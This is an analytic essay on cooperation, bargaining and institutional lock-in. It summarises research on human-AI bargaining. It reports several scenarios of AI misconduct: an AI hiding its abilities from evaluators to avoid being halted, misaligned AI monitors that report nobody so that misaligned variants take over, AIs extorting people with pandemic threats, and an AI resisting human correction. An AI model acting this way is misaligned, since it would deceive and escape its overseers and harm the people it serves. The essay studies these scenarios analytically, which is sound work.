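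*Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (Shen, Jusup and colleagues, 2020) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation, nothing for mutual cheating, and a small fixed payoff for opting out. If strangers meet only once, everyone eventually opts out, however small that payoff is. If players meet repeatedly or know each other's reputations, the option to leave helps cooperation. Cheats disappear because opting out is better than mutual cheating, and the remaining players cooperate because mutual cooperation is better than opting out.

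When players are arranged on a grid and deal only with their four neighbours, cooperators survive, usually alongside cheats, if opting out pays up to about 0.52. Above that level, players who opt out take over, and cooperators die out even before the cheats do. The option to leave thus keeps partners honest when its payoff is modest, but can eliminate cooperation if it pays too much.

*Repeated games with partner choice* identifies the same two effects in a model where players can leave and find a new partner. Leaving lets cheats escape punishment, but it also lets honest players escape cheats. On balance, the option to leave increased cooperation in the model.

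Wilson and Wu (2016), in *At-Will Relationships*, used an experiment with 291 subjects to test how real people respond. Pairs played a repeated game in which mutual cooperation earned each player an average of $1.47 a round and mutual cheating $1.15. After each round, there was an 80 per cent chance that the next would count. In some groups, pairs could not separate. In others, either player could end the partnership, and both then received a fixed sum for each remaining round, from $0.75 to $1.35 depending on the group.

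When players could exit a partnership, 62.6 per cent began by cooperating, compared with 48.5 per cent when they could not. Raising the exit payment had no significant effect on how often people cooperated while a partnership lasted, but it ended more partnerships. With payments of up to $0.95, about half of players or more were still cooperating in the fifth round. With higher payments, only about 37 per cent were, roughly the same as among pairs with no exit.

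At $1.35, theory predicts that both players will leave immediately. (The formula above is less strict, but players in this experiment saw only whether their joint project had succeeded, which made cheating harder to detect.) Yet 53 per cent began by cooperating, and by the fifth round the figure had fallen to 31 per cent. Although only 16 people played this version, the result suggests that people cooperate more than the threshold implies, at least for a while.

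The terms of leaving mattered more than the amount. When the player who left first got $1.25 a round and the other got $0.75, the vast majority left at the first opportunity, even though they would have done better on average by staying and cheating each other. When a judge awarded the larger sum to whichever partner had been more cooperative, players cooperated at very high rates. This suggests a risk for any scheme in which the first to withdraw does best, because agents that compare lenders several times an hour would nearly always be first.

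### Simulations of people mixed with AI agents

These studies of leaving do not involve AI. Other simulations include AI agents in the population, mainly to test whether they make the other members more cooperative. Those other members represent people but are also software, and they usually adapt by copying whoever earns more.

Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, used a game in which each member of a group decides whether to pay 1 into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor r and divides it equally, whoever paid in. In a group of five, a contributor gets back only a fifth of what her own payment adds, so contributing benefits her only if r is at least 5. The researchers replaced varying shares of each player's neighbours with AI agents, let the players' strategies evolve over thousands of generations,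 and compared three policies:

- Agents that always contributed did not make players contribute more. A player receives her share of the agents' money whether or not she pays in.
- When players controlled the agents, they made the agents contribute and kept their own money.
- When agents copied the player's own choice, players began to contribute at much lower values of r.

Copying works because a player's contribution leads others to contribute. If two of her four neighbours are agents that copy her, paying 1 adds 3 to the pot, and contributing is worthwhile once r reaches 5/3, or about 1.67. If all four copy her, r only has to reach 1. But the copying agents must pay their own contributions, and it is unclear who would buy an agent that spends money to reward strangers' generosity.

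Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, are more optimistic about agents that always help, which they call Samaritans. They simulated 100 people playing one-off prisoner's dilemmas and compared Samaritans with "discriminatory" agents, which help only those who cooperate. In this model, people could imitate the agents as well as one another. When earnings had little influence on whom people imitated, Samaritans produced more cooperation because they gave cheats more good examples to follow. When earnings had a strong influence, people noticed that it was profitable to cheat Samaritans, and discriminatory agents produced more cooperation.

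Samaritans may even reduce cooperation. *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (2024) reports that bots that always cooperated made ordinary players on a grid less cooperative when those players strongly favoured imitating high earners. Whether a helpful agent improves a town's behaviour thus depends on how strongly its residents imitate high earners, which is hard to measure. Booker and colleagues also assumed that discriminatory agents could perfectly recognise a person's intentions.

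*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) presents the model closest to the unravelling mechanism. In it, pairs of people create something together and share the benefit. Each person can do their part, have an AI do it with less effort, or do nothing. The AI's work gets worse as more people use it, because developers train new models on the output of old ones. This decline is called model collapse.

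AI's effect depends on whether people would do the task without it. AI always helps with tasks they would not otherwise bother with, such as routine transcription. In one of the paper's examples, the average payoff rises from 0 to 1.6. Other tasks, such as journalism or fiction, are worth doing by hand. If collapse is severe in such a task, some people switch to AI, others keep working by hand, and the average payoff is always lower than before AI arrived. With the paper's example values, half of the people switch and the average payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.25.

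Someone who still works by hand gets as much from her own effort as before but less from partners who use AI, so she is worse off. The AI users are no better off than she is, because otherwise more people would switch. Habit can make the loss larger, because people who get used to AI for transcription may start using it for fiction too.

This result depends on the assumption that AI gets worse with use. Without this model collapse, AI never lowers the average payoff in the model, and AI systems have continued to improve while AI-written text has spread. But a similar result could hold without collapse if something else, such as a loss of variety, made partners' contributions less valuable.

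The simulation in Astobiza's *Do AI agents trump human agency?* (2025) could not measure any loss of human agency, because none of its agents represented people. The agents came in four types, such as cooperators and free riders, and cooperation lasted only when resources were plentiful. *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, a blog post based on the paper, nevertheless concludes that the space for human agency shrinks as agents become more capable. The post also describes a society of 157,000 artificial agents, but according to the paper's abstract, 157,097 was the number of iterations.

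Real people may react less to AI than some of these models assume. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a repeated public goods game with a group member labelled either human or AI. The label had no detectable effect on how much they contributed or what they expected of others. But they saw only anonymous group totals, so they could not single out the AI to blame or imitate it.

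These simulations show how people might behave alongside agents in the same group. They can't show whether agents would cause human cooperation to unravel, because the players have no alternative to the group that improves as AI does, such as dealing with agents elsewhere. Even within a group, formulas for imitation predict real behaviour poorly. Shen and colleagues note that one well-known prediction, that cooperation flourishes in networks with a few highly connected members, failed when researchers tested it on people. Han and colleagues point out that such models also leave out laws that change as people and AI adapt to each other. For example, a legislature that saw mutual insurance collapsing could subsidise it.

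### How agents could make cooperation cheaper

AI agents could also make the condition for cooperation easier to meet. They could raise R by finding partners whose needs fit together better, or lower T by making cheating less profitable. With w at 3, the shopkeepers could not cooperate when R was 3, but if better matching raised R to 3.5, a δ of 0.75 would be enough.

Faster detection also helps sustain cooperation. If cheating goes unnoticed for two weeks, a cheat collects T twice before her partner leaves, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ (T − R)/(T − w). With w at 2, the shopkeepers need a δ of at least 0.82 to cooperate, compared with 0.67 if they notice cheating within a week. Shopkeepers whose δ is 0.8 would therefore cheat if detection took two weeks, but an agent that checked the accounts weekly could keep them cooperating.

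People have long gone to great trouble to get these benefits. Kranton cites research on eleventh-century Mediterranean merchants who shared news of dishonest agents in distant cities and jointly refused to deal with them. AI agents could keep similar records for a street of shopkeepers at almost no cost. They could also take on the judge's role from Wilson and Wu's experiment, working out who had kept an agreement and dividing the proceeds accordingly. But Kranton warns that large networks of this kind may make life harder for people outside them.

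Agents might also help by rejecting unfair offers. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, simulated 100 people who proposed how to divide a sum of money and 100 who could accept the offer or reject it, which left both sides with nothing. Adding agents that always rejected offers below half made people's offers fairer. One such agent was enough when people imitated others with little regard to earnings, but it took about 58 when people nearly always copied higher earners. Agents that made generous offers were less effective, and had no effect in the second case.

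However, enforcement can increase cooperation while reducing what players earn. *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (2024) found this tradeoff with bots that reward or punish players from outside the game.

The same abilities also improve the outside option, which is a more serious difficulty. An agent that can find a shopkeeper a better partner can also find her an alternative to the whole scheme. With δ at 0.8, R must rise by 0.8 for every 1 that w rises, or cooperation becomes harder to sustain. Cutting T by 1 offsets a rise of only 0.25 in w. So among people who care about the future, better monitoring can't make up for much improvement in the alternatives, and agents have to make cooperation itself more rewarding.

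The outcome therefore depends largely on whether people buy agents individually or through the groups they belong to. If the hundred shopkeepers had bought a shared agent to match their days off, and it had added 0.2 to everyone's R, the other seventy could have kept the scheme going after the thirty left. The agent would have had to add 0.56 to give the thirty enough reason to stay and cooperate.

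## What humans can bargain for as AI needs them less

A shop owner whose AI agent can mind the shop doesn't have to ask her neighbours to do it. Similarly, if AI systems could run their own power plants and chip factories, they could do without people, who would then have less to bargain with. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses bargaining theory to argue that as AI becomes more capable, mutual dependence will not ensure that both sides keep gaining whatever the AI's goals, as some people hope it will.

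In the model, humanity and the AI population divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI has goals only in the sense that it reliably acts to bring about certain outcomes. If AI remained a tool with no goals of its own, the model would describe a bargain between the people who control the AI and everyone else.

### Life before AI and life without a deal

Suppose a village catches 100 tonnes of fish a year until a company's trawlers arrive. The company offers to leave the village 60 tonnes a year if the villagers maintain a harbour for the trawlers. If they refuse, the trawlers will fish the same waters anyway, and the village will catch only 50. The village is better off accepting than refusing, and nobody uses force, but it ends up with 40 tonnes less than it had before the company came.

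The village would have 100 tonnes if the company did not exist, and this is its no-interaction baseline. Its disagreement point is the 50 tonnes it would have if the two sides failed to agree. Bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement point. Mohseni borrows the term "mutualism" from biology for a relationship that leaves both parties better off than their baselines. For humans, the baseline is their welfare before AI.

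Even without a war, people could end up with less than they had before if talks failed and AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials.

### When exchange is enough

An AI that doesn't care about people gives up resources only in exchange for their help. The most it will give up depends on its independence, θ, which is the share of its output that it could still produce without them. Suppose it could produce 100 units with all the resources and full human help, and θ is 0.7. Without that help, it would produce 70. If it leaves humans 20% of the resources in exchange for their help, it produces 80, so it gains from the deal. It would gain from any such deal that left humans less than 30% of the resources.

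How much humans need depends on what they can do with it. Before AI, they had all the resources. If AI makes each unit five times as productive in human hands, they need only a fifth to be as well off as before, so the share they need, x_h, is 0.2. The AI also has to leave them enough to sustain the labour and institutions it relies on, a share written x̄. A deal that benefits both sides exists only if

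θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

With x̄ at 0.05 and x_h at 0.2, exchange alone can protect humans only while the AI's independence is below 0.8. At 0.9, the AI would produce 90 units alone and 80 with human help, so it would refuse to trade. If resources became fifty times as productive in human hands, x_h would fall to 0.02. Then x̄ would be the larger share, and the limit would rise to 0.95. The AI's capability doesn't affect the limit, because an AI ten times as capable would produce 900 units alone and 800 with human help, and would still refuse.

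When the condition holds, a good deal exists, but humans may not get it. Suppose humans would have half their pre-AI welfare if the two sides failed to agree. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power could keep them at that level by leaving them about 8 per cent of the resources, even if it could produce nothing without them. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. The condition held in 62 per cent of them, but both sides ended up better off without any alignment in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

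Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted. Cells still contain mitochondria, which supply their energy, but most of the mitochondria's genes have moved to the cell nucleus, which now controls them. But the microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their work. Domesticated animals also survive, but on terms set by their owners, which is not what people hope for from AI.

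### Threats and rival suppliers

Humans also have leverage if they can damage what the AI values. Suppose the AI needs nothing from people, so that θ is 1, but they could destroy 30 of the 100 units it produces. The AI would lose less by leaving them the fifth of the resources they need than by fighting. If its output grew to 1,000 units and the possible damage stayed at 30, humans could destroy only 3 per cent of output, and the AI would refuse to leave them that share. Mohseni assumes that human threats will weaken in this way. Even while the threat worked, the AI would be better off if humans did not exist, so the relationship would not be a mutualism.

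People gain no leverage from an AI's dependence on them if it can make them compete to supply what it needs. Suppose two identical regions can each maintain an AI's data centres. Each region's welfare was 100 before AI and would be 50 without a contract. If one region asks for terms worth 80, the other can ask for 79, and so on until both ask for 50. Neither region then gains anything by providing maintenance, even though the AI may be unable to run without it. The regions could do better by bargaining jointly, but each would have to resist undercutting the other, as the shopkeepers had to resist cheating.

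Competition among AIs to work with humans raises the human share, but never above 1 − θ. If θ is 0.9, humans could get at most a tenth of the resources, no matter how many AIs were bidding. That is half of what they need in this example.

A few people may therefore end up with the leverage. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5 per cent of the population controls something the AI needs, such as chips. This group keeps its pre-AI welfare without any goodwill from the AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92, while everyone else needs a good deal of goodwill at 0.5. The result assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. Without those assumptions, they would need no goodwill at 0.5 either.

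### How much the AI would have to care

Once the AI needs nothing from people and their threats no longer affect it, people keep their pre-AI welfare only if the AI cares about human welfare. In the model, alignment, α, is the weight the AI gives to human welfare, and the remaining weight, 1 − α, goes to the AI's own goal.

Leaving humans the share x_h costs the AI κx_h of its own output, where κ is its capability, measured as output per unit of resources. In return, humans get their pre-AI welfare, b_H, which is about 0.63 on the model's scale. For the AI to prefer this to leaving them nothing, αb_H must exceed (1 − α)κx_h, which means that

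α > κx_h / (κx_h + b_H).

With x_h at 0.2 and κ at 10, the AI gives up 2 units of output, and α must be above about 0.76. With κ at 100, it gives up 20 units, and α must be above about 0.97. These are minimums, and they would rise to about 0.84 and 0.98 if the AI had all the bargaining power. The exact figures depend on the units for welfare and output, so only the upward trend is meaningful.

That trend depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as capability grows, an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to the AI relative to its value to people. An AI that tries to prove as many theorems as possible might fit this premise, but one that only keeps a building at 20 degrees would not. Mutualism required an alignment of 0.9 or more in 42 per cent of the runs where the value of the AI's goal grew with capability, and in none of the runs where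 it didn't.

Growth could also reduce the share of resources needed to support people. If their productivity rose tenfold along with the AI's capability, they would need 2 per cent of the resources instead of 20, and the minimum alignment would stay at 0.76. Mohseni doubts that this could continue indefinitely, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far. Even if people needed very little, that would not by itself give an indifferent AI a reason to provide it.

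### Selection among AI variants

Even if developers built AIs that cared enough, these might lose out to others. Hendrycks (2023) made an early version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, claiming that if some developers build altruistic AIs, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will tend to do better.

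Mohseni works out when sanctions can prevent this, assuming that AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose aligned variants leave humans a 0.2 share of their resources and keep 0.8. Misaligned variants leave humans nothing, but monitors catch them four times out of five and take half of what they have. Misaligned variants therefore lose 0.4 on average and keep 0.6, which is less than aligned variants keep, so they die out.

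Now suppose the monitors come from the same AI population, and misaligned monitors report nobody. When a quarter of the population is misaligned, the expected sanction falls to 0.3. When half is misaligned, it falls to 0.2, and both kinds of variant keep 0.8. The tipping point is therefore a misaligned share of 1 − 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. Misaligned variants die out below that share and take over above it. The more aligned variants leave for humans, the smaller the misaligned share needed to take over. If they left 0.3, the tipping point would be only 0.25.

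Companies today choose which AI systems to copy, and they can choose ones that treat people well. Mohseni accounts for this by counting any loss that a misaligned variant suffers as a sanction, including when a developer retires it or customers leave. The result is compatible with a good outcome if people can still tell the variants apart and are willing to give up the more profitable ones. One well-aligned AI would not be enough, because less caring AIs could rely on it to support people and grow faster themselves.

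### Bargaining before the leverage is gone

People could try to use the leverage they have now to secure good terms for later. But an AI whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep those terms, so people may prefer to halt its development, even when both sides would gain from continuing it.

Mohseni gives an example in which capability rises from 2 to 100. If the AI has no alignment, humans halt the transition in 65 per cent of the later situations modelled, which leaves both sides worse off. That share rises to 86 per cent at an alignment of 0.8, then falls to zero at 0.998. Moderate alignment makes halting more common because it gives people a better deal at the start, and so more to lose. A binding commitment would avoid these losses, but it would have to restrain an AI that might later outwit its enforcers.

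People also need to know when to halt an AI. Suppose permission to continue is worth 100 to an AI, and evaluators have a 30 per cent chance of noticing if it hides its abilities. Hiding them then gains the AI 70 on average, so it will do so if the downsides of hiding amount to less than that. An aligned AI has the same incentive, so concealment is not evidence of bad goals. This assumes that people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and Mohseni recommends not basing the decision on capability alone.

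### Comparative advantage and wages

The economics writer Noah Smith disputes the idea that people lose their economic value once AI can do everything better. His argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026, a repost of a 2024 essay) relies on comparative advantage, the principle that each party does the work for which it gives up the least. In his example, a unit of computing can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces only $200. Using the AI as a doctor means giving up $2,000 of engineering, so it makes sense for the human to see the patient.

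In a 2025 paper that Mohseni cites, the economist Pascual Restrepo reaches the bleaker conclusion that once machines can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human work. The two arguments differ mainly over how expensive computing will be. In Smith's example, replacing an hour of the doctor's work takes a fifth of a unit of computing, which could earn $400 in engineering. If computing became so plentiful that the same amount earned only $4, nobody would pay her more than $4 for that hour. Smith expects computing to stay expensive because a richer society will keep finding valuable uses for it.

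Smith makes an important exception if companies can turn energy into more computing, because they might then bid up the price of energy until people can't afford food. He thinks other bottlenecks make this less likely, such as the cost of a chip factory, which doubles about every four years. He still favours laws that keep data centres from taking too much land and energy. His argument also assumes that people own the AI, so the protection it describes depends partly on governments that still answer to their citizens.

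The forum post *On comparative advantage and AGI* objects that comparative advantage guarantees neither enough jobs nor wages above subsistence. People still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. Mohseni similarly objects that comparative advantage implies only that humans add something to the AI's output, when they must add more than they need. If their help accounts for 5 per cent of output and they need 20 per cent of the resources, an indifferent AI won't give them what they need.

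### Contracts, property and shared law

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Under present law, they argue, a company can switch off or reprogram an AI whose goals differ from the company's, so the AI has reason to strike first, and so do humans. In the game they use to model this conflict, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets a payoff of 5,000, and each side gets 1,000 if both attack. Each exchange of goods gives both sides 3, so after 1,667 exchanges, each has gained more from trade than it would have from attacking a peaceful opponent.

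This calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just increase the number of exchanges required, but it can also make any number insufficient. If an AI valued each exchange 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series would be worth only 3,000 to it, and it would do better by attacking. Mohseni's objection to the proposal is essentially that the gain itself would shrink as the AI needed people less. If the gain shrank by 0.1 per cent each time, the total would also be 3,000.

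Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if humans have nothing to offer. They rely on comparative advantage to keep human work valuable, but note that an AI can copy itself and so may not be short of time. They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace, such as the lower level of religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. But both groups were human, and neither was becoming able to do without the other.

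Punishing an AI that breaks a contract also requires knowing which AI broke it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes "algorithmic corporations", which people would own and AIs would run. Each would hold its own assets, which a court could seize. The paper predicts that badly governed corporations would run out of money, leaving those whose AIs share coherent goals. This selection would make AIs respond more predictably to fines but would not make them care about people.

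In a 2009 blog post excerpted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want neighbours who respect their property. Hanson argues that if robots kept the peace with humans through the same law they used among themselves, people could live on their savings in a "comfortable if not central place", even if their work were worth nothing.

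Hanson's view challenges Mohseni's assumption that AI's losses from conflict will shrink relative to its output. If other AIs enforced the law, the penalties for breaking it could grow along with the AIs' capabilities. Mohseni replies that people would then depend on the enforcers caring about them or having some built-in constraint, which is itself a form of alignment. But enforcers might protect human property without caring about humans if weakening that protection would put their own property at risk.

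History suggests that rulers can exclude a group from the law's protection, though doing so can hurt their own economy. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants could not recover loans to anyone the Inquisition imprisoned, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants. The seizures badly damaged Portugal's trade, but that did not save the victims. AIs might also find it easier to reassure one another that they would take property only from humans.

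### A superintelligence that lives off human output

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) argues that an AI far more capable than people wouldn't necessarily take everything from them at once, even if it cared nothing for them and wanted ever more resources. If people could move to the territory of a rival AI, taking too much would drive them away. If they couldn't leave, a patient AI would still do better by taxing them than by ruining them.

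Suppose the AI can either seize 100 units now and only 10 a year afterwards, because people stop producing more than they need, or tax people 40 units every year. Taxing is better for the AI if it values next year's output more than two-thirds as much as this year's, since (100 − 40)/(100 − 10) is about 0.67. Thompson warns that making AIs short-sighted, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could backfire. Even an AI with only one chance to steal might pay people in advance if they refused to produce a surplus until it did.

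This reasoning depends on AI wanting what people produce. If the AI could drive people off the same land and use its own machines to get 50 units a year from it, seizing the land would beat taxing them, however patient the AI was. Thompson relies on comparative advantage to rule this out. The argument also sets a lower standard than mutualism, because people who pay a tax and get nothing in return may be worse off than before AI.

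### An AI that neither needs people nor minds them

Matthew Barnett disputes that people are in danger once AI no longer needs them. In the comments on his post *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he argues that as people become less important to the economy, harming them becomes easier for AIs but also less worthwhile. Hunter-gatherers, for example, almost never stand in the way of anyone else's plans, so few people have reason to attack them. Barnett expects that humans could still retire comfortably.

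Another commenter replies that AIs could extort people by threatening them with a pandemic, then repeat the threat and demand more. The settlement would get worse for people as they had less to offer and became easier to defeat. Barnett answers that even then people would probably be no worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much wealth. But more total wealth doesn't ensure this, just as the trawlers could multiply the total catch and still leave the village with 60 tonnes.

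Mohseni accepts Barnett's conclusion if the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything that people have, in which case people would keep their pre-AI welfare even if no bargain succeeded. The disagreement is therefore mostly about AIs with insatiable goals, which could always use more land and energy and would want people's even if people never got in their way. Barnett raises the comparison with wild animals, which people often kill just by clearing forests, but he doubts that AIs would treat humans similarly.

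Modest goals might not be enough if people also want to be able to correct the AI. Mohseni considers an AI with a limited goal and nearly all the bargaining power. Suppose control over the AI accounts for half of human welfare, and no gain in consumption can compensate for losing it. If people would use full control to correct the AI half the time, an AI whose goal was otherwise fully satisfied would accept this only if its alignment were at least 0.5. If they would always correct it, the minimum would be 0.67, because more frequent correction interferes more with the AI's goal.

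## How institutions become hard to change

Even people with plenty of leverage can get stuck with rules they dislike, because abandoning a rule that everyone else follows leaves a person worse off. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes an imaginary island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and there is no custom about which side of the road to use. At first people drive on both sides. Once one side happens to get well ahead, everyone else soon switches to it. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and by then offering a few drivers a small reward to change sides would achieve nothing.

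### Arthur's model of competing standards

Arthur turned this idea into a model and published its best-known version in 1989. Suppose lenders in a region can choose between two standard loan contracts, a plain one that people can read easily and a coded one that AI agents can process directly. New lenders arrive one at a time in random order. People run half of them and agents run the other half. Each lender chooses a contract and keeps it. A lender gains 19 euros a month from using the contract it prefers. Each earlier lender with the same contract adds another 2 euros, because matching loans are easier to resell.

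If P lenders already use the plain contract and C use the coded one, a lender run by people gets 19 + 2P from the plain contract and 2C from the coded one. It chooses the coded contract if 2(C − P) is more than 19, which means the coded contract is at least 10 lenders ahead. Lenders run by agents likewise choose the plain contract if it is at least 10 ahead. Until either contract leads by 10, each newcomer follows its own preference, and the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings in a coin-tossing game. After that, every newcomer chooses the leading contract, so its lead can only grow.

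In general, an adopter who naturally prefers standard A gets a + rn_A from it and b + rn_B from standard B, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters and r is the gain from each. She switches to B when

n_B − n_A > (a − b)/r.

A newcomer choosing between two standards holds out longer against the more popular one if she strongly prefers the other or gains little from doing what others do. Arthur proved that one standard eventually locks in, though nobody can tell in advance which. If popularity instead made a standard less attractive, for example by creating queues, newcomers would choose whichever was behind, and the two would end up sharing the market equally.

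The winning standard can also be worse for everyone. Puffert reproduces an example from Arthur in which all adopters have the same tastes. Standard A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 but gains 0.3. Every newcomer chooses A, so B is never adopted. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 after the same number.

Delay makes this mistake more expensive to correct. Paying newcomers to choose B until it was as attractive as A would cost a total of about 63 at the start, but about 383 after 90 adoptions of A. Arthur also warns governments that try to keep two such standards in balance that a small subsidy will not revive the one that has fallen behind, and a large subsidy may drive out the other.

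### When agents outnumber people

The odds change dramatically if people run fewer than half of the new lenders. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a short mathematical note, gives a formula for unequal arrivals. If p is the share of new lenders run by people, and a lead of 10 locks in either contract, the chance that the plain contract wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)¹⁰).

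| Share of new lenders run by people | Chance that the plain contract wins | Average number of arrivals before lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100 |
| 40% | about 1.7% | about 48 |
| 10% | about 3 in 10 billion | 12.5 |

When people make up 40 per cent of arrivals and agents make up the rest, one side eventually wins the market, and the chance that people win it is well below 40 per cent. The agents' small advantage recurs with every arrival, so people are rarely lucky for long enough to overcome it. A more uneven split also means that one side wins sooner, which leaves less time to intervene.

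These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. The lead of 10 is invented, and the odds are sensitive to it. People with 40 per cent of arrivals would win about 12 per cent of the time if a lead of 5 were enough for lock-in, but about 0.03 per cent of the time if it took a lead of 20. Stronger benefits from matching reduce the lead needed, which gives the smaller group a better chance of winning through an early run of luck.

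The calculation also starts with no lenders, whereas people have already built real institutions for human use. If the plain contract began with a lead of 10, every agent would adopt it, even if no more human-run lenders arrived. The shopping agent Muse does something similar when it fills in stores' ordinary forms. Lock-in can therefore protect human institutions as well as replace them.

This protection fails if agents gain enough from their own rules to use them even when few others do. Suppose the coded contract were worth an extra 1,900 euros a month to lenders run by agents, instead of 19. They would then adopt the plain contract only if it led by more than 950 lenders. If it led by 100 and people ran 40 per cent of new lenders, that lead would disappear after an average of about 500 new lenders, and about 50 more would lock in the coded contract. Human rules are also vulnerable where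 no rules are established yet, such as in payments between agents.

Arthur's model leaves out several ways of avoiding lock-in. Adopters in the model never revise their choice, although a real lender could switch contracts when its old loans ended. No company owns or promotes either standard, and no legislature can require one. If agents could easily translate each contract into the other, lenders would gain little from using the same one, and both contracts might survive. Arthur notes that two standards can also share a market if the benefits of adoption level off.

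Expectations work in the opposite direction. If adopters care about which standard others will use in future, Arthur expects that even a poorly founded belief about which one will win can come true. Lenders might adopt the coded contract just because they had heard that agents would soon dominate lending. Conventions that agents develop among themselves could become standard in the same way, even if all the adopters are agents.

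### Why politics is prone to lock-in

Institutions have much in common with standards. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, argues that shared experience gives people matching expectations, which let them coordinate without anyone directing them. He also says that an organisation's channels and codes for passing on information are like durable equipment. If a clerk has spent ten years learning a filing system, the organisation would lose its investment in that learning by changing the system.

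In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) argues that self-reinforcement is at least as common in politics as in markets. He starts from four causes of self-reinforcement that Arthur identified for technologies: set-up costs, learning, the benefits of doing what others do, and expectations about what others will choose. He then describes four features of politics that strengthen these effects.

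One reason institutions become hard to change is that political success depends on collective action. A shopper can buy an unusual car whatever others buy, but few people will work for a new party unless they expect many others to join, and a party that comes second may win nothing. Organisations that have already attracted enough members therefore have a large advantage over new ones. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research on 58 American voluntary associations that had each, at some point, enrolled about 1 per cent of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least five decades, and Pierson points out that many groups that fell below it remained large. But 19 is fewer than half, and the study covered only groups that had once been very successful, so it shows that organisations can last, not that they usually do.

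Politics also has many institutions packed closely together, and people cannot easily leave most of them. An unhappy employee can look for another firm, but a law binds even those who voted against it. People then train for jobs and build businesses that depend on the law. If a regulator required lenders to report every loan in code, the cooperative would need coded contracts whatever its members preferred, and its accountants would have a stake in keeping them.

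Those who hold authority can also use it to get more. A government with a slim majority might rewrite the electoral rules to favour itself, win more easily next time, and then change more rules. Eventually its opponents may stop resisting because they expect to lose, which makes the imbalance larger and harder to see. This could happen even if nobody benefits from following the same rule as others, and even if most people would gain by leaving at once.

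Finally, the effects of political decisions are hard to judge. A company that makes bad products soon loses money, but a bad education policy may take twenty years to do visible harm, and by then many other changes could also explain it. People tend to interpret such ambiguous evidence to fit what they already believe. AI might reduce this problem by helping voters trace the effects of a policy, or make it worse by encouraging legislators to write rules that few people can understand without AI.

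Pierson adds that people often cannot correct political mistakes even after noticing them. A failing public agency rarely has a competitor that could take its customers. Politicians who change course face the downsides before the next election, while the benefits may come after someone else has taken office. In 1981 the American budget director David Stockman declined to address the long-term finances of Social Security, the public pension system, because he did not want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

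Legislators also deliberately make some rules hard to repeal, often for good reason. A monarch who can seize property at will may find that nobody invests, so everyone can gain if he gives parliament control over taxes. The cooperative's members might want a rule that protects their savings from a temporary majority. Resistance to change is therefore not harmful in itself, but a rule that agents' owners helped write could be as hard to repeal as one that protects savers.

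### How common harmful lock-in is

Economists disagree about whether bad standards often survive. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, point out that dependence on the past is often harmless. Someone who starts parting their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing. In other cases, people choose a standard sensibly and later learn that another would have been better. Liebowitz and Margolis consider this regrettable but not inefficient, because nobody could have known. They count an outcome as a market failure only if people passed up a better one that was feasible given what they knew and what it would have cost.

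They expect the prospect of profit to prevent most such failures. In Arthur's example, a company that owned standard B could spend the 63 needed to attract early adopters, then recover the money by charging for B once it had become far better than A.

The most famous test case is the QWERTY keyboard, which an inventor designed partly to stop the keys of early typewriters from jamming. As Puffert recounts, David argued in 1985 that QWERTY became the standard mainly because early schools and manuals taught touch-typing on it. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. August Dvorak's rival layout of the 1930s failed to spread, although David cited evidence that typists would recover the cost of retraining within ten days.

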